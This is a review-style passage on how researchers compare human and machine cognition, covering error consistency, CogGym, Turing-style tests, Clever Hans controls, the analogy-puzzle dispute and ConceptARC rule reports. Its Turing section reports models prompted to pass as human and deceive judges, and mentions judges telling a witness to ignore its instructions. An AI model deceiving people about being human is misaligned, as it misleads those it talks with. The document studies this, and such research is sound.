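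Suppose two respondents are each 80 percent accurate. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so their expected agreement is 68 percent. If they agree on 84 percent instead, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Out of 100 questions, they both miss 12, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

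A score of 1 means the two respondents miss exactly the same questions, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict. The scale goes down to −1, as *LAION-C* (2025) explains. If the two respondents never missed the same question, they would agree on 60 percent of the questions and score −0.25.

A large gap in accuracy between a person and a machine limits their error consistency. If the person is 80 percent accurate and the machine 95 percent, the score can't exceed about 0.35. Even if the person misses every question that the machine misses, most of the person's mistakes are on questions that the machine gets right.

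Models can also be accurate without answering like people when the gap is smaller. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on 80 black silhouettes from 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and truck. They compared the results with the answers of ten people from an earlier experiment. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those 34 matched the error consistency of an average pair of people.

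| Respondent | Correct answers | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its errors were much less like people's. Higher accuracy doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5.4 Pro was the most accurate model, and its errors were still as similar to people's as two people's errors are to each other, on average. Athreya and Malladi attribute such differences to how developers train the models, which is hard to check for commercial models because their training is mostly secret.

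Opus 4.6 scored 0.589, while one of the ten people scored 0.616 when compared with the whole group. Scores for pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so Opus 4.6's score doesn't show that it answers more like people than a person does. The models' scores are also uncertain because there were only 80 images, and many of the 34 may not really be more accurate than people.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer a respondent gave. If a person calls a bear a dog and a machine calls it a truck, the measure counts them as agreeing. Athreya and Malladi therefore also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer. Opus 4.6 did so on 81.2 percent of the images, more often than it was right, so it must have repeated some common human mistakes.

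Researchers also need several people to answer each question if they want to know how consistent people are with one another. In *LAION-C*, only one person classified each image, which was enough to compare models with people but not people with other people.

### Shared judgments

Error consistency requires an answer key, which many of the 258 experiments in CogGym don't have. Wu and colleagues took the experiments from 100 published papers, mostly about common sense. Participants judge, for example, who is to blame for an accident, what a speaker meant or how objects will move. A single specification for each experiment generates both the web page shown to people and the prompt given to a model. The researchers checked the conversions and asked the original authors to review them.

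Each of the 50 models answered every question ten times. The main measure of fit, R², is the square of the correlation between the model's average answers and people's. R² is 1 if the two sets of averages have an exact straight-line relationship and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. A model could therefore score 1 even if it rated everything 20 points too high or, because the correlation is squared, if its ratings were the exact reverse of people's.

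A second measure compares the full distributions of answers and ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1. For the joke that half of the participants rate 0 for irony and half rate 100, a model that always answers 50 has a distance of 0.5, because each of its answers would have to move by half the scale to match the human distribution.

Models vary much less than people when answering the same question repeatedly. GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent and Claude Opus 10 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore asked each model to predict how a group of people would answer, and used that prediction for the second measure. This made the models look more human-like. For text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median distance was 0.11 with predictions and 0.29 with its own repeated answers. A good score on this measure shows that a model can predict how people's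 opinions divide, even if its own answers don't divide in the same way.

No model can be expected to fit human averages perfectly, because a different group of people would have produced slightly different averages. To estimate this limit, the researchers calculated *split-half reliability*, which is how well the answers of one random half of the participants agree with those of the other half. They averaged the results of 100 random splits, then corrected for the fact that each half contains only half of the people:

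corrected correlation = 2 × correlation ÷ (1 + correlation)

If the halves have a correlation of 0.93, the corrected figure is about 0.96, and squaring it gives an R² of 0.93.

| Measure | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², average of all models | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², best model on experiments with enough data to estimate human reliability | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
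| R², people compared with people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Distance between distributions, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance between distributions, people compared with people | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distance between distributions, answers spread evenly over all options | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Comparing the best video score of 0.43 with the human score of 0.92 is misleading, because the human score covers only experiments with enough individual answers. On almost the same set of experiments, the best model scored 0.23. It also predicted the distribution of people's answers only slightly better than an even spread would. Only Gemini and Qwen models have video scores, but the order was the same when the researchers compared models tested on all three formats.

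Some disagreements between people and models are easy to understand. In one experiment, participants saw three numbers that an unknown program had produced, 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Two of 11 people said yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, because all the numbers are odd. People also seemed to consider how close a number was to the examples. In another experiment, 28 of 29 people recognized a bicycle under a cloth, while the same three models nearly always chose a table. These cases aren't typical, because Wu and colleagues picked them for their extreme disagreement.

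Larger models' answers fit people's answers better, at least among models whose developers publish their size. Once the researchers took size into account, newer models fit significantly better only for video. Over two years, agreement with people rose much more slowly than scores on science, mathematics and programming tests.

### Checking the CogGym results

Poor agreement could also come from unreliable human data or mistakes in converting the experiments. To test this, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. Their averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one video experiment, the figures were 0.92 and 0.21. However, in three of the 15 experiments, Gemini was slightly closer to the original participants than the new participants were. The 0.84 may be a more realistic target for a model than the split-half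 figures, because it includes the variation that comes from testing new people on a new website.

In the contamination check, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the most titles correctly, 29 out of 175. Gemini 3 Flash named 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 named 5, and neither of these two agreed with people significantly better on experiments whose titles it came closer to recalling. A model could still have learned a study's results without remembering its title, but that would tend to raise its agreement with people, so contamination is unlikely to explain the low scores.

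Models might also differ from people because they reason better. Wu and colleagues reply that they chose experiments on which people do nearly as well as possible. Only 11 of these experiments had published accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also tended to match people more closely on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. In many of the other experiments, participants make subjective judgments, for which nobody can say what a superhuman answer would be.

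This reply is convincing for mistakes such as the one about the bicycle, but weaker as a general rule. There were only 11 experiments, and Gemini didn't outperform people overall, so the results can't show what happens when a model becomes much more accurate than people. In the silhouette test, where most models outperformed people, some of the more accurate ones resembled people less.

CogGym also leaves out much of what psychologists study. It doesn't analyze response times, which can show that a person found a question difficult even when they answered correctly. It has no interactive tasks, such as repeated bargaining or experiments in which each question depends on the previous answer. An average across experiments also doesn't show what a model is missing. A model might work out what a character wants but not how much effort the character is willing to make. The newest models tested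 date from April 2026, so later ones may do better.

### Turing's game with modern models

In Turing's game, unlike the experiments so far, the machine tries to pass as human. It succeeds if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Critics have called the game too easy, because judges are fallible, and too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people on Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge talked to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, which had a median of eight messages each.

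All the language models were told to convince the judge that they were human. Some were also given a persona to play, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules, served as a check that judges were paying attention. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | All games |
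|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without any change to the model. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five prompts in an earlier study, so they deserve part of the credit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. GPT-4o never received the persona, so its 21 percent success rate doesn't show how well it could have done.

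If judges could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, so they did notice a difference. They drew the wrong conclusion from it because the character GPT-4.5 played fit their idea of a human better than the actual human did.

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. To explain their choices, they most often cited a witness's writing style, such as a typing error. Some judged a witness human because it lacked knowledge they thought any AI would have, and these verdicts were among the most accurate. To pass, a machine therefore has to avoid showing such knowledge. Judges who typed nonsense or told a witness to ignore its instructions also did well, but few tried this.

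Llama won 49 of its 108 games with students, or 45 percent. That isn't significantly below half, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent, so the result doesn't establish that students couldn't tell it from a person. The students were better judges than the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask about life on campus.

Another study, with 205 people on Prolific, extended the games to 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The two models with personas won 56 and 59 percent of the time, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. So the models can keep up the imitation for longer than five minutes, at least with judges who don't know them or share a background with the human witness.

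### Imitation in six tasks

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended the idea beyond conversation. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. Then 1,916 human judges took 72,191 tests. In most tests, a judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and decided whether it came from a human or a machine. Half of the answers were human, so a judge who guessed would be right about 50 percent of the time.

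| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Giving a word associated with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming an image's main color | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Looking around an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. In the language tasks, they called more than half of the machine answers human. Telling judges that half of the answers came from people made no significant difference, and neither did a short training session with feedback. Experts in AI were better at recognizing machine answers but not human ones.

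Human and machine answers can differ in ways that a judge misses. Zhang and colleagues trained simple computer programs as judges, which correctly identified 72 percent of human image descriptions and 83 percent of machine ones without seeing the images. The programs had far more training than the people. When the programs had only as many examples as the people received with feedback, people were better at judging image descriptions and about equal at judging conversations. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect in conversation but the easiest for the trained program, so its sentences had patterns that people overlooked.

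Some tasks are also poor tests because people don't know what human behavior on them looks like. Few people have studied eye movements, for example, and when the researchers placed a record of eye movements on the wrong image, judges did no better than chance at spotting the fake.

Judges did much better when they could ask their own questions. In live, three-way conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they identified the machine every time, sometimes because it refused a question and replied that it was an AI. In a follow-up with 28 people and a Llama model without such safeguards, judges made mistakes, though fewer as conversations got longer. Most of the systems in the study are now old. GPT-4o, the newest general model tested on all six tasks, was close to indistinguishable from people on each.

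### What each method measures

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Whether people and machines fail on the same questions | Which wrong answers they give |
| CogGym | Whether people and machines make similar judgments | Response times and behavior in interactive tasks |
| Turing-style tests | Whether a machine can pass as a person | Differences that judges don't notice |

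A system can do well by one method and badly by another. A machine with a good persona might win Turing's game but make very different mistakes from people in a vision test. In the image-description task, Zhang and colleagues found that the systems that scored highest for accuracy weren't always the best imitators.

A policy article in *Science* goes further, arguing against using imitation of people to judge progress in AI. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research center at the University of Cambridge, summarizes its view that Turing's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debates about artificial general intelligence. That is a good reason not to use imitation as a general measure of ability, but imitation still matters for preventing online fraud.

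A company that wants to use a model in place of survey participants needs to know whether the model reproduces people's judgments, including their disagreements. Close resemblance is a disadvantage for a hospital that wants doctors to check a machine's diagnoses, because the doctors may miss errors they share with the machine. When a doctor and a machine are each right 80 percent of the time, both will be wrong in 4 cases out of 100 if their errors are unrelated, and in 12 if their error consistency is 0.5.

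## Ruling out other explanations

A machine's answers can closely match people's without coming from the ability a test is meant to measure. The best-known example of this problem is the horse Clever Hans. In 1904 many experts in Germany believed that he could do arithmetic, read a clock and recognize playing cards, because he tapped out the right answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture.

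### Clever Hans and the control experiment

Skeptics first suspected that the trainer was secretly signaling to the horse. But Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed the conditions in two ways. He used questioners who didn't know the answer, and he hid the questioner's face from the horse. Hans failed in both cases. The possible explanations predict different results:

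| If Hans... | Questioner doesn't know the answer | Questioner's face is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| does arithmetic | Right | Right |
| hears a cue in the questioner's voice | Wrong | Right |
| sees a cue in the questioner's face | Wrong | Wrong |
| **What happened** | **Wrong** | **Wrong** |

Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to sums, did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer. This ruled out arithmetic, because a horse that can add doesn't need the questioner to know the sum. Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner's face, which showed that he was getting the answer from it. This second result would have proved less on its own, since even a horse that could add might do badly if it couldn't see who was talking to it. Pfungst concluded that Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in people's expressions. Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own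 face even when he tried, so honest questioners had been giving the answers away without meaning to.

Researchers who compare people and machines can use the same procedure:

1. State the ability that the answers are supposed to show.
2. List other ways of arriving at the same answers.
3. Find a condition in which these explanations predict different answers.
4. Test both people and machines in that condition.

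Running the original test again can't distinguish between the explanations on the list, because they all predict the same result. People need to be tested in the new condition too, because the change may have made the task harder for everyone. If people's scores fall as far as the machine's, the drop is poor evidence that the machine was using a trick.

Control experiments test only explanations that someone has thought of. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers checked for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill. When they made it bounce only at the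 bottom, after it had been pushed down, the babies' preference switched to the character that had pushed it down. When it bounced in both scenes, they chose each character equally often. The lead researcher of the original study replied that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a much larger repeat of the original experiment, in 37 laboratories, found no significant preference for the helper.

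### The dispute over letter strings

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) began a similar exchange about language models. It tested GPT-3 on puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times those of 57 students in Los Angeles. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 64 percent of the time. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle.

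GPT-3 also did better than 40 students on digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with the last entry missing. Webb and colleagues had invented these puzzles, so GPT-3 couldn't have memorized them. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

Alternatively, GPT-3 may have relied on its familiarity with the alphabet and with puzzles of this type. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) explains how to test this with "counterfactual tasks", which require the same reasoning under unfamiliar rules. Only a general skill should carry over to the new rules. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), applied this idea to letter strings by shuffling the alphabet. Their version begins x y l k w b f z t n, so b f z t changes to b f z n.

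Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea more systematically. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. They also changed the digit matrices by moving the gap away from the last position or replacing the digits with symbols.

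| Puzzle | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets together | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| Digit matrices, gap at the end | 72% | Not tested | 81% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, gap anywhere | 77% | Not tested | 48% | 48% |
| Matrices with symbols for digits | 70% | Not tested | 79% | 79% |

The letter-string figures combine the ordinary alphabet with the changed ones. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the changed ones, especially symbols. On harder puzzles, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters, both people and models did badly, and the contrast between them was smaller.

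In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the shuffled alphabet also tests counting. To see that one letter is two places after another, a solver has to find both positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. On this account, counting was an auxiliary demand that hid the models' skill at analogy.

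The researchers tested the explanation by giving a version of GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. The model used code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from that of about 200 people. Without code, GPT-4 was right 21.7 percent of the time. The coding version scored 22.5 percent on the same puzzles when the researchers told it not to use code, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference between the versions. GPT-4 was right only 10.8 percent of the time when they asked just how far apart two letters were, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

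In a 2024 draft of the reply, Webb and colleagues reported that the coding version got 9 of 10 puzzles of one type wrong. In those nine, it assumed the wrong distance between letters instead of using code to measure it. In the one it got right, it used code. The counting explanation predicts this pattern. They also repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet, in case the published one had entered the training data, and the scores barely changed.

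Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter comes next, and GPT-4 nearly always answered correctly when they asked it for the next or previous letter in a changed alphabet. In their view, turning letters into position numbers replaces the puzzle with a more familiar one about arithmetic. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that the model did so without help.

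The counting explanation seems strongest for puzzles that skip a letter, where the solver has to work out a distance, and is weaker for those that need only the next letter. It doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4's score on digit matrices fell from 81 to 48 percent when the gap moved. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was, so it could interpret the layout. One possible reason is that a model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, while an earlier gap requires it to use numbers that come later.

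The disagreement is also partly about which system to judge. GPT-4 with a simple prompt lacked people's flexibility, while GPT-4 with code could handle at least some of the unfamiliar puzzles. Both claims can be true because they are about different systems.

### Later models

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the digit-matrix experiment with another model, Mixtral-8x7B, and found results in the same direction, so the finding wasn't peculiar to GPT-3. But because they used the original puzzles, the result fits both explanations.

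The models in the letter-string dispute are now old, and later ones reason at length before they answer. The closest test of a later model is probably a small experiment in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out how some colored grids change and applies the same change to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a number for each color. The numbers are arbitrary, so replacing them with symbols such as ! and & shouldn't matter to a solver who understands the puzzle.

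GPT-5.2 did worse when symbols replaced the usual numbers in the puzzles. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on the original ARC puzzles and from 23 to 15 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the numbers. However, symbols may also be harder for a model to read, and the team didn't give people the symbol version. The model still solved most of the original puzzles with symbols, so familiarity with the numbers can't explain all of its success.

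### Answers and rules on ConceptARC

Researchers can also ask respondents how they reached an answer. Beger and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside or above and below. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) produced a finished grid and a written rule for each puzzle, once from text and once from images. The human answers and rules came from an earlier study in which people saw only images.

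The team sorted the rules into three kinds. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses a different idea, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the designer's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number assigned to each color, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but those numbers are arbitrary, and Gemini's finished grid was wrong.

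The table gives results for models that could run code. The last column includes wrong answers that came with the intended rule. Its figures for text and for humans combine percentages published in the study.

| Respondent and format | Correct answers | Correct answers backed by the intended rule | Puzzles with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 72% | 46% |
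| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 80% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29% | 70% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 79% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 58% | 14% |
| People, images | 73% | 74–91% | At least 54% |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 76 percent of the 480, slightly more than people did, but it stated the intended rule for only 57 percent of all 480. Its accuracy therefore overstated how often it had found the intended rule, and so did Gemini's. This wasn't true of Claude, which often stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong grid.

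With images, all three models had worked out more than their accuracy showed. Gemini found the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Much of Gemini's trouble was with seeing and drawing, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that it couldn't grasp these ideas at all.

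The comparison with people is less certain. For 19 percent of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear for Beger and colleagues to classify. Of the rest, 91 percent had the intended rule, well above any model's share with text. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 74 percent, about the same as o3's. The true figure is probably closer to 91 percent, since someone who writes an unclear rule may still have had the right idea. People might also have noticed patterns in the numbers if they had seen the text version, but the team didn't test this.

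### Whether stated rules reveal the process

A rule that someone writes down may not be the one they used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's grid followed its stated rule, and it did more than 90 percent of the time in every setting they examined. The rules were therefore probably related to the answers. But a model could reach an answer in some other way and then write a rule to fit it, as a person might justify a guess afterward. Mitchell, who worked on the study, calls such reports only a first approximation to an explanation.

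The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules received the same classification all three times for only 54 to 56 percent of the puzzles. The overall share of rules in each class was stable, so the study is better evidence of a model's general habits than of how it solves a particular puzzle.

A new grid can provide a stronger test. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, an experimenter could make those two objects the largest on the grid. A solver who uses position would still remove them, while one who uses size would remove different ones. If the answers still fit the stated rule as the grids change, the rule is probably a good description of what the solver does, even if the solver's internal steps are unknown.

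### A method from animal research

Animals can't state the rules they follow, so researchers have to choose the right test conditions to identify them. *Principles of animal cognition for LLM evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) applies this approach to language models, using transitive inference as a case study. Transitive inference means working out from "A is over B" and "B is over C" that A is over C.

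The three-item version is a weak test. An animal that gets food for choosing A over B, and B over C, may choose A over C just because A has always brought food and C never has. Researchers therefore often train animals on a longer series, from A to E, and test them on B and D. Each of these brought food in one pair but not in the other, so a simple count of past rewards gives no reason to prefer B. Even this test doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, B might seem better because it appeared beside A, which always brought food.

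A language model needs different controls. If the question is whether an elephant is bigger than a mouse, the model can answer from general knowledge without using the statements in the prompt, so the experimenter should use invented names. If the statements always run from the tallest person to the shortest, the model could succeed by choosing whichever name came first. Shuffling the statements or asking who is shorter would reveal this. People should take the same versions of the test, because shuffled statements are harder for them to follow too.

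### Evidence from inside the model

Two explanations may predict the same answers in every condition that anyone has tried. Researchers can then look for differences inside the model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report a three-stage process in models that complete abstract patterns. Suppose a model sees "ba do ba" and has to continue "ke lu" in the same way:

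- Components in the early layers of the network represent the syllables as abstract variables, something like X Y X, according to which ones match.
- Components in the middle layers use that pattern to predict that the next item is X.
- Components in the later layers retrieve the syllable that X now stands for, "ke".

This kind of process would work for syllables the model had never seen together, so it is evidence against the idea that models only recall similar strings. It doesn't show that GPT-4 used the same process on shuffled alphabets, because outsiders can't examine GPT-4's internal workings and a model may use different methods for different tasks. Webb also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent evidence in the letter-string dispute.

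A model might not use a component that seems to represent a pattern. Researchers can check by disabling the component and seeing whether the model's answers change. This is the same kind of test as hiding the questioner's face from Clever Hans.

### Two opposite errors

People who believed in Clever Hans credited him with an ability because his behavior looked human. Millière and Rathkopf warn of the opposite error, anthropocentric bias, which leads people to deny that a machine has an ability because it doesn't show it as a human would. They describe two forms of this bias. In auxiliary oversight, a researcher overlooks an auxiliary demand and takes a failure as proof that the ability is missing. In mechanistic chauvinism, a researcher insists that the machine use human methods.

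The ConceptARC rules show how hard it can be to avoid both errors. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini decided what to erase by checking which cells touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as an unintended rule because it substitutes connections between neighboring cells for the idea of containment. But checking for a path to the edge is a sound way to tell whether something is outside a closed outline of any shape, so the rule could work on many new puzzles, even though most people wouldn't put it that way.

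In another puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, and it chose the color that filled the smallest share of the area around it. This rule worked on the examples but would fail whenever the bottom shape was mostly uncovered or a shape above it was hollow. Both rules count as unintended, but only Claude's is clearly a shortcut. Both are failures if we want to know whether a model thinks in human terms, but how widely each rule works matters more if we want to know whether the model can solve new problems of the same kind.

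Beger and colleagues object to treating a high score as proof of humanlike reasoning. They don't call unintended rules wrong, and they accept that unfamiliar methods can be useful in science, but they argue that people will find it easier to work with systems that share human concepts.

### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell recommends six principles for testing the mental abilities of machines, drawn from research on babies and animals:

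1. **Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities.** A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified.
2. **Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design controls.** The researchers who studied babies' preferences kept doing this for 17 years.
3. **Vary the questions.** Lewis and Mitchell asked which of two stories was a better analogy for a third. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People were right 78 percent of the time in either order.
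4. **Be curious about how the answers come about.** Many young children can count aloud before they understand that the numbers stand for quantities.
5. **Separate performance from competence.** Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth. They may know it is there but forget to look, or be unable to coordinate the movements.
6. **Study failures and welcome negative results.** One study found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent.

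Following these principles takes more work than running a benchmark, and researchers may get little credit for it. Mitchell complains that AI conferences, where most of the field's work appears, often dismiss attempts to repeat or extend earlier experiments as "incremental". Researchers who report that a model's success has a more mundane explanation often hear that their results aren't worth publishing, because the next model will be better.

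## What matching human performance shows about cognition

Even if a system matches people on new questions under fair conditions, and control experiments rule out the obvious tricks, these results do not settle whether the system has the ability the questions test, uses the same mental process as people, or understands what it is doing.

### From answers to an ability

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no pattern of answers can prove intelligence by itself. He imagined a machine whose programmers have written out and stored every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

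Jilk describes a program that looks up answers to published test questions, which is a small version of Block's machine. Jilk's program can't answer new questions, but Block's machine can, because by definition it has a reply to everything a judge could ask. Block's point is therefore logically correct, however many new questions a system answers.

In practice, nobody could build the machine. If the judge sends ten messages and each could be any of 1,000 sensible ones, the programmers need to prepare for 10³⁰ conversations. Even a one-page story has 10²⁰ versions if it contains ten details that can each vary in 100 ways. The language model Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion adjustable numbers, fewer than one for every billion versions. A model of that size that does well on randomly chosen versions must be using a method that works for many of them.

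That method may still be narrower than the ability the test is meant to measure. A shortcut that works on 90 percent of new questions will get 20 in a row right about 12 percent of the time. This is a good reason to vary the structure of the questions as well as their details, and to inspect the system where possible, as Jilk recommends. If the system keeps succeeding, we can reasonably conclude that it has the ability over the range of questions tested.

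### The same answers and the same procedure

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a program can match a person. A program is *weakly equivalent* to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is *strongly equivalent* if it also gets from input to output by the same procedure, using the same basic operations. Equal scores are evidence of weak equivalence at most.

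Adding 47 and 38 illustrates the difference. At least three procedures give 85, but each makes different problems slow and leads to different mistakes.

| Procedure | What makes a sum take longer | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored answer | Nothing about the numbers | Any number, if the stored answer is wrong |
| Count up from 47, one at a time | A larger second number | 84 or 86, from losing count |
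| Add the columns and carry the 1 | More columns, more carrying | 75, from forgetting to carry |

Researchers can learn about the procedure someone uses from response times and errors, even when most answers are right. They can also make the task harder in a particular way and see where performance gets worse. For example, if people have to remember a list of words while they add, those who hold a carried digit in memory should have more trouble with sums that need carrying, while those who look up stored answers should not.

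Response times and errors are better for ruling out a procedure than for establishing one. If a system is just as fast and accurate on sums that require carrying as on those that don't, it probably isn't adding column by column. If carrying slows it down, it may be adding by columns, or it may be using another method and checking its answer more carefully when the digits are large.

Researchers also have to decide how closely two procedures must match to count as the same. Pylyshyn observed in 1979 that if we put no restrictions on a model of the mind, any program with the right outputs qualifies, and if we apply every possible restriction, only a whole human being does. A useful claim falls between these extremes. For example, one might claim that a person and a machine both add by columns, whatever their neurons or circuits are doing.

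### Response times and the length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this text is a rough counterpart to human response time. In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most.

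*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 between the averages for the different types. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only seven averages and almost any measure of difficulty would separate simple sums from ARC puzzles. The correlation of 0.57 is more informative. It means that human response times account for about a third (0.57²) of the variation in reasoning length among similar problems, when both are measured on a logarithmic scale.

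That is a real finding, since nobody designed the models to spend their effort as people do, but it doesn't establish strong equivalence. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that two systems that work differently can spend their effort in similar ways if each adapts to the demands of the task. The psychologist Marin Dujmović made a similar objection, noting that a bird and a car both take longer to go farther, even though they move in different ways.

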